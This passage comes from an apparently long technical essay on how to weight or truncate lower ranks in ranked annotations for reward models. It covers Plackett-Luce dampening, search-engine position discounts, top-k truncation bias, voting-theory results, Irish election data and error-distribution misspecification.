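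Equal weighting did better in the same simulation than the average estimates suggest. For the five smallest of the nine coefficients, the standard full-ranking model had a smaller root-mean-squared error than first choices alone, even though 60% of the simulated people couldn't complete the ranking properly. With 1,000 people, the reduction in variance outweighed the bias for these coefficients. The full-ranking model did worse on the four largest coefficients, where shrinking towards zero adds the most error.

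Van Dijk also applied the model to a survey in which 91 students ranked six computer game platforms. The model gave smaller standard errors than the alternative models, and he found the division of the students into classes plausible. The simulation is the stronger evidence, because 91 students is a small sample for estimating both preferences and abilities.

A single dampening parameter can reproduce the noise from everyone being a bit careless, but not the noise from some people guessing. Suppose half the annotators choose between the last two responses properly and half toss a coin. For a one-point gap, the better response wins 62% of the time, which corresponds to a dampening parameter of 0.47. For a three-point gap, it wins 73% of the time, which corresponds to 0.33, so any single value will be wrong for some pairs.

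Castelein and colleagues combined the two ideas. In their model, a person working down a ranking moves between phases with different noise levels, at points that can vary from person to person. They fitted several models, all of which allowed preferences to differ between people, to a Dutch survey in which 2,261 people ranked 16 political goals. When each stage had its own noise scale, the scale rose from 1.00 for the first choice to 4.54 for the last, which corresponds to a dampening parameter of 0.22. The estimated gaps between goals were much larger than in the standard model, and some grew more than others. Measured against caring for immigrants, the score for maintaining order went from 2.45 to 4.04, while the score for defence forces went from −0.77 to −2.22. The overall order of the goals stayed roughly the same.

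The best-fitting model included a phase between full accuracy and pure guessing, with a noise scale of 2.3, and allowed for people becoming accurate again near the bottom of their rankings. It fitted better than the model with one noise scale per stage and the model with all-or-nothing classes, and it used fewer parameters than either. The middle ranks in this survey were therefore probably noisier than the top ones, but not random. A weight that falls steadily with rank would also undervalue the lowest rankings of people who know exactly which option they like least.

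However, unusual tastes can look like poor ability. Castelein and colleagues warn that a model without preference differences will probably classify someone with atypical preferences as a noisy ranker. Fok and colleagues' model, which doesn't allow for such differences, had put 4% of the respondents to this survey in the class that could not even pick a favourite accurately. Castelein and colleagues' version put almost nobody there. In *Modelling heterogeneity in rank-ordered data*, a bachelor's thesis that Fok supervised, Vijfvinkel (2017) found that different models led to contrary conclusions about which kind of difference was present, taste or ability, in both simulated and real data. Annotators of AI responses usually judge many prompts each, so a consistent but unusual pattern in their rankings can show that they aren't guessing. This should make unusual taste easier to separate from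 poor ability than in a survey where everyone submits one ranking.

### Position discounts from search engines

Research on search engines offers another reason to give lower ranks less weight, and it has nothing to do with noise. People look mostly at the first few results, so a mistake at the top of the page costs more than one further down. The standard measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), gives each result a gain for its relevance and multiplies it by a discount for its position,

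$$\frac{1}{\log_2(\text{position}+1)},$$

which is 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43 for the first four positions. It then adds up the results and divides by the total for the best possible order. If A, B, C and D have gains of 3, 2, 1 and 0, swapping A and B lowers the total before that division by 0.37. Swapping C and D lowers it by 0.07, about a fifth as much.

A measure based on sorting is awkward to train on directly because small changes in the scores usually leave the order unchanged. LambdaRank avoids this problem by multiplying the ordinary pairwise gradient by the change in NDCG that would result from swapping the two items. The positions in that calculation come from the model's current order, so the weights change during training. The weights also depend on the items' gains, so LambdaRank gives more weight to pairs that differ more in quality as well as to pairs near the top. LiPO, a method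 for training language models on ranked lists, uses weights of this kind.

Position-aware ListMLE is closer to the formulas above. The search literature calls training with the Plackett-Luce loss ListMLE. The position-aware version multiplies each stage's term by a weight that is smaller for lower ranks. One steep choice is $2^{K-i}-1$, which gives the three stages of a four-response ranking weights of 7, 3 and 1. These are loss weights in the sense used above, and they don't change the assumed noise.

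Someone can therefore favour position discounts even if they believe the bottom of every ranking is perfectly reliable. If that belief is right and the model is flexible enough to represent the true scores, the discounts bring no benefit in the long run and make the estimates somewhat less precise. They help when the model is too simple to fit every comparison, because they shift its errors to the lower ranks, where errors matter less.

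The argument from search engines fits some uses of a reward model better than others. A developer who generates many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one mostly needs the top ranks to be right, much as in search. In reinforcement learning, however, the reward model has to score whatever the language model writes, including the mediocre responses it writes early on. Rank within a set is also a poor guide to quality across sets, since the best of four bad answers still gets rank 1 and the full weight.

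### Learning the dampening parameters

A developer with full rankings could estimate the dampening parameters together with the reward model. With nine responses per prompt, this adds seven parameters to estimate, since the first is fixed at 1. Nair, Bhat and colleagues suggest writing each one as the exponential of an unrestricted number to keep it positive (*On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*). The gradient for $\lambda_i$ is the score of the response the annotator picked minus the model's expected score. If annotators at stage 5 keep picking responses that the reward model scores highly, $\lambda_5$ goes up.

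Estimating so few numbers doesn't take much data. In the running example, with known scores and a true stage-3 parameter of 0.5, 1,000 rankings would give a standard error of about 0.045. But the developer doesn't know the scores. Choices depend only on the ratio of signal to noise, so stage 2 alone can't distinguish small gaps from noisy choices.

They differ in the overlap between stages. In the earlier example, clarity is worth 1.5 points and politeness 1. If both qualities affect choices at stages 1 and 2, first choices give 1.5 and 1, and second choices, with a dampening parameter of 0.5, give 0.75 and 0.5. The lower ranks then improve the estimate of how much clarity matters relative to politeness, while the first choices alone set the overall scale. The one-parameter example has only a scale to estimate, so stages 2 and 3 add their 0.33 units of information only if the developer already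 knows the dampening parameter, and add nothing if it has to be estimated freely.

In the original version of the clarity example, politeness decided first choices and clarity decided second choices. A model with clarity at 1.5 and a parameter of 0.5 and a model with clarity at 0.75 and no dampening fit these data almost equally well. The data are therefore little help in choosing between them, even though this is the case in which equal weighting reversed the annotator's preferences. When the same qualities matter in the same proportions at every stage, ignoring the noise does little harm to the order. Dampening is most useful between these extremes, when the stages depend on different mixtures of qualities but share enough of them to identify the parameter. Showing annotators random sets of responses helps, because the same kinds of response then compete for first place on one prompt and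 third place on another.

Neural reward models can be overconfident about the data they were trained on. To correct for this, a developer can train on first choices, freeze the network, and fit one multiplier per stage, including the first, on rankings the network has not seen. Dividing each multiplier by the first removes the network's general overconfidence and leaves the dampening. The developer can then retrain on all the ranks with the resulting values. But a low multiplier at stage 3 could mean that annotators guess there, or that a network trained to pick winners is bad at telling poor responses apart. In the second case, dampening would give less weight to the data that could fix the problem.

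Estimating a separate noise level for each choice can itself introduce error. Castelein and colleagues simulated people who made 15 choices in a row with constant noise, fitted a model that let the noise vary between choices, and rescaled the results so that the least noisy choice had a noise scale of 1. A coefficient whose true value was 1 was estimated at 1.17 on average, because the lowest of 15 uncertain estimates tends to be too low. Fixing the first stage's scale at 1 in advance avoids this error. Making the parameters follow a simple curve, such as $\lambda_i = \lambda^{i-1}$, also leaves less room for error, but it cannot represent annotators who are careful at both ends of a ranking.

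All of this assumes that annotators apply the same standards all the way down the ranking and only get noisier. If someone picks the best response for its accuracy and then sorts the rest by length, multiplying all the scores by 0.5 doesn't describe the change in standards. Castelein and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their model. A separate multiplier for each quality would handle it, but they expect such a model to overfit when there is little data per person.

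## The case for discarding lower ranks

Guessing the dampening parameters wrongly can produce worse scores than ignoring the lower ranks. Truncation removes that risk because the developer doesn't have to model the noise in the discarded ranks. An estimate from first choices alone also depends on only one of the annotator's decisions, so it remains valid even if the later decisions don't follow the same model.

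Truncation also suits developers who use a reward model only to pick the best of several responses, since the first-choice loss trains it to predict which response people would choose first. It may make annotation easier too. Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020) argue in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* that people often find it easier to identify their top preferences than their bottom ones.

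### What the annotator reports

The simplest format is the first choice only. In a top-$k$ format, the annotator ranks the best $k$ of $K$ responses, and *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model* (2023) writes the result as a ranking that ends in "others". The loss is the Plackett-Luce loss stopped after $k$ stages:

$$L_{\text{top-}k} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

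The inner sum still runs to $K$, so the unranked responses stay in every denominator. If A, B, C and D score 2, 1, 0 and −1, keeping only the top two ranks gives a loss of 0.440 + 0.408 = 0.848.

Some annotators name their best two without saying which is better. The probability of that answer is the sum of the probabilities of the two orders it allows. For A and B, that is 0.428 (A then B) plus 0.200 (B then A), or 0.628. *Estimating Preferences from Coarse Rankings* (Albagli, 2026) shows that a specialised econometric model for such answers is algebraically the same as treating them as rankings with ties, which standard statistical software can already do.

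In a best-and-worst format, annotators pick the best and worst responses and leave the middle tied. If A is best and D is worst, B and C could be in either order, and the two possible rankings have a total probability of 0.452. With nine responses, the middle seven have 5,040 possible orders, but Albagli's equivalence gives the same probability in a form with only 128 terms.

### Testing how many ranks to keep

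Truncation leaves the developer to choose $k$. Chapman and Staelin (1982), in *Exploiting Rank Ordered Choice Set Data within the Stochastic Utility Model*, a marketing paper, proposed letting the data decide. The analyst fits the model to first choices alone, then to second choices alone, then to both together with one shared set of coefficients. If the same preferences and the same noise produced both stages, sharing coefficients should cost little fit. The test statistic is

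$$2\left[\ell_1(\hat\beta_1) + \ell_2(\hat\beta_2) - \ell_{12}(\hat\beta_{12})\right],$$

where each $\ell$ is a maximised log likelihood. In large samples, and if the coefficients really are equal, it follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are coefficients. If the statistic is too large, the analyst keeps only first choices. Otherwise the analyst pools the two stages and tests the third against them, and so on until a stage fails.

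The test's result depends heavily on the amount of data. In the one-parameter example, suppose the true dampening parameter at stage 2 is 0.5. With 30 rankings, a test at the 5% level would fail to detect the difference about six times in ten, and the analyst would pool stages that should be kept separate. Detecting it four times in five takes about 90 rankings. With 33,000 rankings, about the number of prompts in InstructGPT's training set, the same test would usually detect a difference even if the true parameter were 0.97, although pooling would then shrink the estimate by only about 1%. A developer with that much data should consider the size of the difference as well as whether the test detects it.

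A rejection may also mean that annotators became noisier or that they started to care about different things. The analyst can separate these by adding a free dampening parameter to the pooled model, so that only a change in the relative importance of qualities leads to a rejection. If the stage passes this test, there's little reason to discard it, since the developer now has an estimate of its noise. If it fails, dampening can't fix the problem, and truncation looks better.

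Stopping at the first failure makes sense only if reliability falls steadily. Castelein and colleagues' survey respondents seemed to become accurate again near the bottom of their lists. The test would stop somewhere in the noisy middle and never reach those ranks. (It is also hard to count degrees of freedom for a neural network, so a developer would have to freeze most of the network and test a few coefficients or a single multiplier.)

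### Ignoring an order without deleting responses

Truncating a ranking by keeping only the top $k$ responses and training on the pairs among them introduces bias, even if every annotator follows the Plackett-Luce model perfectly.

If responses A, B and C have first-choice probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true odds of A over B are 2 to 1. The annotator ranks A first and B second with probability 0.6 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.45, and B first and A second with probability 0.3 × 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.257. Among rankings where A and B take the top two places, the odds of A over B are therefore only 1.75 to 1.

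The cause is selection, as with adjacent pairs. When one of the two responses wins, the pair stays in the data only if the other comes second. That happens 86% of the time when the weaker response wins but only 75% of the time when the stronger one does, so the data loses a larger share of the stronger response's wins than of its defeats.

For the top two of any number of responses, the odds of $i$ over $j$ in the surviving pairs are

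$$\frac{1-p_j}{1-p_i} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{p_i}{p_j},$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that $i$ is the first choice. If both chances are small, the ratio on the left is close to 1 however different the responses are. The next table applies it to A, B, C and D.

| Pair | True gap in scores | Gap implied by top-two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.76 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.18 |
| C over D | 1 | 0.06 |
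| A over D | 3 | 1.00 |

D gets into the top two only when an annotator likes it unusually well, so the remaining data greatly overstate its quality. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) works through a case with three items whose weights (exponentiated scores) are 14, 5 and 1. When only the top two are kept, the odds of the first item over the second fall only from 2.8 to 2.5, but the odds of the first over the third fall from 14 to 3.17. The paper describes the remaining pairs as no longer coherent with a Plackett-Luce model. But the odds of the second over the third are now 1.27, and 2.5 × 1.27 is about 3.17, so the three odds fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the wrong scores. A developer who checked the fit on one such set would therefore not detect the error.

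Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that if Plackett-Luce holds, keeping only the pair at any two fixed ranks preserves the order of the responses, because the better item still wins more often than not. Without that assumption the order can be lost, and they construct a population in which one item comes first in 80% of rankings, yet loses every comparison left when an analyst keeps only the second and third ranks. In their test on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, keeping a pair at fixed ranks from each person recovered the full-data ranking less accurately than keeping a random pair, although both methods kept one comparison per person.

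The remedy is to compare each of the top $m$ responses with every response ranked below it, following the rule for consistent pairs in Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues' *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013). *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives the number of such pairs among $k$ responses as $m(2k-m-1)/2$. With $m=2$, four responses yield five of the six possible pairs, leaving out only the comparison between the third- and fourth-ranked responses, and nine responses yield 15 of 36.

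With first choices alone, the calculation is even simpler. After the same set has been shown repeatedly, it needs only $i$'s share of the rounds that either $i$ or $j$ won. In the example, that share tends to 0.6/0.9, which gives the correct odds of 2 to 1. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) restates a bound on the error, under which the chance of overestimating the share by $\eta$ or more is at most $e^{-2v\eta^2}$ when there are at least $v$ such rounds. For 200 rounds and an error of 0.1, that chance is below 2%.

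Deleting responses is safe if the choice of what to delete does not depend on the ranking. A developer who is short of computing power can drop a random response from each set, because the Plackett-Luce probabilities for the remaining responses keep the same form. Dropping the worst response causes problems because that choice depends on the ranking.

Best-and-worst answers cause a similar problem. With four responses, they give five pairs, since the best beats the other three and the two in the middle beat the worst. By the same rule, only the three pairs that include the best response are safe to use. The comparisons for a middle response are incomplete because the answer doesn't show how it ranks against the other middle response. If a developer uses all five pairs from the running example, the one-point gap between B and C is estimated at 1.17 points. Summing the probabilities of the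 rankings consistent with the answer avoids this error. The problem doesn't arise with three responses, since naming the best and the worst determines the whole order.

### How much work truncation saves

The annotator has to read every response in every format, so truncation saves only the effort of sorting. One rough measure of that effort is the number of two-way comparisons that a perfectly efficient sorter would need in the worst case. The next table compares this number with the information each format provides, measured as before in independent pairwise comparisons, assuming equally good responses and equal noise at every stage.

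| Annotator reports | Comparisons needed, 4 responses | Information | Comparisons needed, 9 responses | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | 3 | 1.5 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Top two in order | 4 | 2.8 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Best and worst | 4 | 3.6 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Full ranking | 5 | 3.8 | 19 | 12.3 |

By this measure, collecting only first choices is inefficient. Picking the best of nine responses takes 42% of the comparisons needed for a full ranking but yields only 15% of the information. Picking the best and worst is much more efficient, yielding about two-thirds of the information for about two-thirds of the comparisons. With four responses, it loses almost nothing and takes one fewer comparison than a full ranking.

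People don't sort like efficient algorithms, and comparing the seventh and eighth of nine long answers may take more thought than any other comparison. Timing annotators would measure this effort better than counting comparisons. Khetan and Oh cite crowdsourcing research in which people were more efficient at comparing items in batches than at either ranking them fully or picking the top one, so both of those methods may be bad choices.

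The high figure for best-and-worst also depends on the Plackett-Luce model. Under that model, a response finishes last by losing every stage, which is strong evidence against it. An annotator who scans the set for the worst response follows a different process, and may identify it more or less reliably than the model implies. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) asked people how positive various words and phrases were, and got more reliable results from best-and-worst answers than from the same number of ratings. That is still a reason to prefer the format to ratings, but they did not compare it with full rankings, and a phrase takes far less reading than a chatbot's answer.

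### How many ranks are enough

Voting researchers have studied a simpler version of the same problem. They assume that each voter has a complete ranking of $m$ options but reports only the top $k$, and work out how large $k$ must be to identify the option that would win if voters reported their full rankings. The required $k$ depends on how the winner is defined and how much voters agree.

In *Efficient Voting via The Top-k Elicitation Scheme*, Filmus and Oren start with the hardest case, in which every ranking is equally likely, so no option has a real advantage. They consider rules that award points by position. The Borda rule gives $m-1$ points for first place, $m-2$ for second, down to zero for last, and it needs $k$ to be a constant share of the list. A harmonic rule, which gives $1/i$ points for place $i$, needs only about $\log m$ ranks. If the points fall geometrically, for instance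 by half at each place, about $\log\log m$ ranks are enough.

Their method splits the variance in an option's points into a part that the top $k$ ranks reveal and a part that stays hidden. If the revealed part is large relative to the hidden part, the hidden points will rarely overturn the apparent winner. With nine options, the first choice alone accounts for 30% of the variance in Borda points and 81% of the variance in harmonic points. The top three ranks together account for 71% of the variance in Borda points. So truncation loses little if the developer cares mainly about which options rank highest, but a lot if every position counts equally.

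The harmonic result is fragile. Filmus and Oren construct a population in which two options compete to win and half of the voters rank both far down the list. Even the harmonic rule then needs a constant share of the ranks, because the information that decides the winner is in the lower ranks.

Agreement among voters helps far more than a clever rule does. In the Mallows model, rankings scatter around one shared order, and each pair a voter reverses multiplies the ranking's probability by a number $\phi$ between 0 and 1. Filmus and Oren note that first choices identify the best option if $\phi$ is below 1 and there are enough voters. Ayadi and colleagues simulated elections with seven options and 100 voters under the Borda rule. The next table shows how often truncated rankings picked the same winner as full ones.

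| Agreement among voters | First choice only | Top two |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ($\phi=0.7$) | 90% | 95% |
| Weak ($\phi=0.9$) | 59% | 77% |
| None ($\phi=1$) | 43% | 58% |

Developers of reward models rarely have a hundred judgements of the same seven responses, because they usually spread their annotators over many prompts. The reward model therefore has to pool first choices across prompts, which works only as well as it can recognise the same qualities in different responses. Its task is also harder than finding a winner. *Efficient vote elicitation under candidate uncertainty* (Boutilier, Filmus and Oren, 2013) studies a closer problem, in which some options may become unavailable after people have ranked them. A voter who listed only one option contributes nothing if it becomes unavailable, so second and third choices are valuable as substitutes. A reward model is always in this position,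 because it has to score new responses that the annotators didn't see.

Filmus and Oren gave each unranked option the average of the leftover points. In simulations with 20 options and 2,000 voters, this found the winner more often than giving unranked options zero points. Ayadi and colleagues compared the two treatments with seven options and found very similar results for the Borda rule.

### When people choose where to stop

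So far the developer has set $k$. If annotators may stop whenever they like, the length of a list becomes part of the answer.

Boonstra and Krauss (2020), in *Inferring a consensus problem list using penalized multistage models for ordered data*, studied 32 physicians who each read three patient cases and listed the medical problems in order, stopping when they thought the list adequate. Their model treats stopping as one more option that competes with the remaining items after the first choice. With no dampening, the probability of stopping before stage $s$'s choice is

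$$\frac{e^{\theta_0}}{e^{\theta_0} + \sum_{j \text{ remaining}} e^{r_j}},$$

where $\theta_0$ measures the ranker's fatigue. If $\theta_0$ is zero in the running example, an annotator who has ranked A stops with probability 0.20. After A and B the probability is 0.42, and after A, B and C it is 0.73. People become more likely to stop as the remaining options get worse.

A short list is therefore evidence that the unlisted responses are poor, and a developer who applies the ordinary top-$k$ loss ignores that evidence. Stopping could also provide information about absolute quality, which rankings lack, because raising every score equally makes stopping less likely. But this requires fatigue to be about the same from one prompt to the next. In this model, an annotator who stops after one response because they are tired looks the same as one who found the others worthless.

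The physicians' lists give some support to keeping only the top ranks. In the first case, 26 of 32 physicians put pneumonia first. They agreed much less further down: 23 listed osteoarthritis somewhere, but only one had it in the top four. In the hardest case, however, no problem was the first choice of more than eight physicians, so truncating those lists would have left the disagreement in place. Disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean carelessness, since two careful physicians can reasonably put the seventh problem in different places.

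A person may also leave an option off a list because they never thought of it. In *Bounding Consideration Probabilities in Consider-Then-Choose Ranking Models*, Aoki-Sherwood, Bregou and colleagues (2024) assume that each item has its own probability of being considered and that the person ranks only the items they considered. They prove that an analyst can't, in general, identify those probabilities from top-$k$ lists, even with unlimited data and knowledge of every item's true score.

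It is still possible to set limits on how often people consider an item. If one item has a higher score than another but reaches the top places less often, people must be overlooking it. Suppose it reaches them a quarter as often, and people consider the lower-scored item half the time. The odds that they consider the higher-scored item are then at most a quarter of even odds, or 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues applied such bounds to an experiment in which people named the three US states that had contributed most to the country's history. They estimated the scores separately, from people who had rated ten states they were shown. Missouri came to mind at most 11% of the time, and Massachusetts and Virginia each at least 59%.

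Annotators have all the responses on the screen, so skimming is a bigger concern than forgetting. Someone who finds a good answer third in a set of nine may not read the last four closely. Even the first-choice loss would then lower the scores of responses that the annotator never judged. Asking for a full ranking at least makes annotators look at each response.

Finally, people may leave out options they like. Albagli notes that economists can read a list of job or college applications as the applicant's favourites if the chances of admission are uniform. Otherwise, a student may skip the best university because applying seems hopeless, and an analyst who takes her list at face value will conclude that she prefers the places on it. In Chile, applicants may list up to eight degree programmes, but *Desirable Rankings* (Aryal, Morrill and Troyan, 2026) reports that the medical applicants it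 studied ranked only about three on average. Awarding Borda points from these lists favoured programmes with large applicant pools, regardless of quality. Annotators don't compete for the responses they rank, but they have other reasons to stop early, such as payment per prompt, and a fixed $k$ prevents them from doing so.

### What the discarded order was worth

Truncation makes score estimates less precise for mediocre and bad responses. The last table gives the number of truncated answers a developer would need to match the precision of 1,000 full rankings, assuming that A, B, C and D each have a separate score to estimate and that every stage is equally reliable.

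| Annotator reports | For the gap between A and B | For the gap between C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Best only | 1,400 | 9,100 |
| Top two in order | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| Best and worst | 1,200 | 1,000 |

First choices provide a fair amount of information about A and B but very little about C and D, because annotators choose C first only 9% of the time and D only 3%. Noisier lower ranks would narrow the ninefold difference, but it would take a lot of noise to eliminate it. Asking for both the best and worst responses keeps nearly all the information about C and D, because annotators usually choose one of those two as the worst.

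As with position discounts, losing precision among poor responses matters less to a developer who uses the reward model only to pick the best response than to one who uses it for reinforcement learning. A developer can recover that precision while still asking only for first choices, by showing annotators some sets that contain only poor responses. Annotators would then compare C and D fresh rather than after making two other choices, but the extra reading would add to the cost of annotation.

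## Are lower ranks noisier, or is the statistical model wrong?

Econometricians began to distrust lower ranks because of a pattern in their own estimates. If the Plackett-Luce model is right, fitting it to first choices, to the top two ranks or to whole rankings should give the same coefficients, apart from sampling error. In practice the coefficients often change a lot. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, trace this finding to Chapman and Staelin's 1982 paper, the one that proposed testing how many ranks to keep. They credit Hausman and Ruud with noticing that the coefficients often shrink steadily towards zero as each lower rank is added, a pattern called attenuation. (Hausman and Ruud's 1986 working paper, listed by the library catalogue EconBiz, had an application to the demand for mobile and portable telephones.)

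Careless lower ranks would produce attenuation, as in the earlier one-parameter example. The usual explanation was that ranking many options is tiring and that people find it easier to say what they like best. Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi suggested in 1992 that people might even change how they decide as they move down the list.

But coefficients can also shrink when everyone ranks carefully. This happens if people have different tastes and the analyst fits one set of scores to all of them, or if the errors in people's perceived scores don't follow the Gumbel distribution. Only carelessness is a fault in the data, so the explanations have different consequences for a reward model.

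### Irish voters

Irish elections are useful for studying attenuation because voters rank the candidates. Gormley and Murphy analysed the 29,988 valid ballots from the Dublin West constituency in the 2002 general election, where nine candidates stood. The leading candidate, Brian Lenihan, won 27% of first preferences, but the Plackett-Luce model fitted to all the ranks estimated his support at 18%. The Green candidate won 3%, and the model's estimate was 7%.

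They also analysed eight polls from the 1997 presidential election, including the exit poll discussed earlier. Its dampening parameters were 1, 0.73, 0.18 and 0, and the final 0 made the choice between the last two candidates look like pure guesswork. But in six of the seven earlier polls, every parameter was at least 0.80. The exception was the poll taken five days before the vote, with parameters of 1, 0.92, 0.73 and 0.63.

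Voters are unlikely to have become that much more careless in five days. A change in the interviews is a better explanation, since the exit pollsters encouraged people to give all their preferences. People who would otherwise have stopped after two names probably filled in the rest with little thought. If so, the exit poll shows the effect of pressing people for a full ranking, as an annotation interface does when it requires one.

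Differences in taste could have contributed too. Suppose half of a group of annotators like short answers and half like long ones. A short, a medium and a long answer score 2, 1 and 0 for the first half, and 0, 1 and 2 for the second. Everyone follows the Plackett-Luce model, with no extra noise at stage 2. The short and long answers each get 38% of first choices and the medium one gets 24%, so a single set of scores fitted to first choices ranks the medium answer last. But among the annotators who chose the short answer first, 68% put the medium one second, while the fitted scores predict 39%. Because the second choices contradict the scores, an analyst who assumes that the dampening parameter lies between 0 and 1, as Gormley and Murphy do, would get a best-fitting value of 0. The annotators' second choices would then look random, even though they aren't.

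Gormley and Murphy allowed for this by dividing voters into blocs, each with its own scores, and choosing between models with a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Undampened models scored better in six of the eight presidential polls. Dampened models scored slightly better in the other two, one of which was the exit poll. This removes most of the evidence in the polls that voters were careless with lower ranks. However, two of the six undampened models include a bloc that supports every candidate equally, with 40% of voters in one poll and 21% in the other. Some of those voters may have answered at random from the first choice onwards.

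In Dublin West the best model had 15 blocs and kept the dampening.

| Stage | One set of scores | Fifteen blocs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.15 |

The blocs account for nearly all the apparent noise in the second and third preferences and about half of it in the fourth. But accounting for them makes the fifth to seventh preferences look increasingly random, when they had looked almost as careful as the first. The median voter in this constituency listed only three candidates, so all the estimates for the later stages come from the minority who ranked more.

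Gormley and Murphy interpret the right-hand column as voters taking steadily less care with lower ranks. The column is the best evidence from these elections that lower ranks are noisier, but the blocs may just be too coarse. Voters who agree about their favourites can still disagree about the candidates they like less, and a bloc that mixes them will make their lower preferences look random. For example, voters in two of the 15 blocs give nearly all their support to the two Fianna Fáil candidates and differ mainly in whom they favour next. Voters in one of these blocs then strongly favour the Progressive Democrats, who had been in coalition with Fianna Fáil. An analyst with only first preferences would have had trouble telling the two groups apart.

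Surveys give similar results. *The perceived unreliability of rank-ordered data* (Yoo, 2012) found that letting preferences vary between people can reduce the instability of the coefficients but not eliminate it, and that data from an Australian survey about nursing jobs were consistent with this. In the Dutch survey of political goals that Castelein and colleagues analysed, later choices still looked much noisier even though the model gave each person their own preferences. However, both models assumed logit errors, as did Gormley and Murphy's model for every bloc.

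### Careful people who look careless

Yan and Yoo's 2014 paper isolates the effect of assuming the wrong error distribution. In their example, people rank three options, X, Y and Z, with true scores of 2.221, 1.111 and 0. Each person perceives each option's score once, with an error, and ranks the options exactly by perceived score. The errors are uniform (every value in a fixed range is equally likely) and have the same variance as the standard Gumbel distribution. The example involves no fatigue, and the second choice is no harder than the first.

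The probabilities come out in 96ths, so it is easiest to imagine 96 people.

| First choice | People | Order of the other two | Split the softmax predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 64 | 44 put Y above Z, 20 put Z above Y | 50 and 14 |
| Y | 25 | 20 put X above Z, 5 put Z above X | 22.5 and 2.5 |
| Z | 7 | 5 put X above Y, 2 put Y above X | 5 and 2 |

The last column is based on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Since 25 people chose Y first and 7 chose Z, the odds of Y over Z should stay at 25 to 7 after X is removed, so 50 of the 64 should favor Y. Only 44 do, so the second choices look less decisive than the first choices.

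This happens because X's win rules out some of Y's highest perceived scores, the ones that would have beaten Z most comfortably. It also rules out some of Z's highest scores. With Gumbel errors the two effects cancel exactly, which is why sorting once by perceived score is equivalent to repeatedly choosing the best remaining option with new errors each time. With uniform or normal errors the effect on Y is larger, so the gap between Y and Z appears to narrow.

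Fitting the standard model to first choices gives scores of 2.213 for X and 1.273 for Y, with Z fixed at zero. Using full rankings shrinks these scores to 1.845 and 0.882, even though nobody ranked carelessly. The same happens with normal errors, where the scores fall from 2.326 and 1.304 to 1.974 and 0.952.

Yan and Yoo then simulated 10,000 samples for each of several error distributions and sample sizes. They applied the usual test of whether first and second choices share the same coefficients, and estimated a dampening parameter for the second choice. The next table gives the results for samples of 500 people.

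| True error distribution | Test rejects | Average dampening parameter at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 5% | 1.01 |
| Uniform | 79% | 0.65 |
| Normal | 78% | 0.67 |
| Logistic | 77% | 0.67 |
| Mixture of two normals | 99.9% | 0.46 |

With Gumbel errors, the test rejects about 5% of the time, as it should. In every other row, it usually indicates that people are inconsistent when they aren't. More data makes this worse. With uniform errors, the rejection rate rises from 22% with 100 people to 55% with 300. A developer with tens of thousands of rankings should expect a rejection whether or not the annotators were careful.

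The false signal also gets stronger further down the ranking, as it would with real fatigue. In an experiment with five options, normal errors and 500 people, the average dampening parameters were 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63 at stages 2, 3 and 4. For a more realistic case, Yan and Yoo simulated 1,195 rankings of four electricity suppliers, using coefficients estimated from a survey. The parameters at stages 2 and 3 were 0.75 and 0.59 with normal errors, and 0.48 and 0.37 with the mixture.

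Those figures cover much of the range that analysts have found in real surveys. None is as low as the 0.18 and 0 in the Irish exit poll, so the shape of the errors probably can't explain that poll by itself. Differences in taste or pressure to complete the ranking could explain the rest. The simulations show that attenuation can occur even when people rank carefully, but people in real surveys may still be careless.

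### What first choices get right

In Yan and Yoo's example, the estimates from first choices reproduce the first-choice probabilities exactly even when the error distribution is wrong. The softmax has a free score for every option, so it can match any set of shares, whatever process produced them. If 64, 25 and 7 people choose X, Y and Z, setting each option's score to the logarithm of its count reproduces those shares. The full-ranking model must also fit the second choices with the same scores, so it fits the first choices less closely. It predicts that 10% of people will choose Z first, when the true figure is 7%.

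This is an argument for truncation if the developer wants to predict which response people will choose from a set like those in the training data. It is weaker when options share coefficients. If an analyst estimates one price coefficient for all electricity suppliers, the model has too few free parameters to match every probability, so even the best fit to first choices is only approximate.

Matching the probabilities also doesn't guarantee correct scores. The gap between X and Y is exactly equal to the gap between Y and Z, but the estimates from first choices are 0.94 and 1.27. The all-pairs loss, which Yan and Yoo did not fit, does better on the same 96 rankings.

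| Fitted to | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of X divided by score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 2.22 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| First choices | 2.21 | 1.27 | 1.74 |
| Full rankings, Plackett-Luce loss | 1.85 | 0.88 | 2.09 |
| Full rankings, all-pairs loss | 1.91 | 0.96 | 2.00 |

In the full rankings, 69 of the 96 people put X above Y, and 69 put Y above Z. The pairs therefore treat the equal gaps as equal. More generally, if the errors are independent and share one distribution, the chance that a person ranks one option above another depends only on the gap between their scores:

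$$P(j \text{ above } k) = H(r_j - r_k),$$

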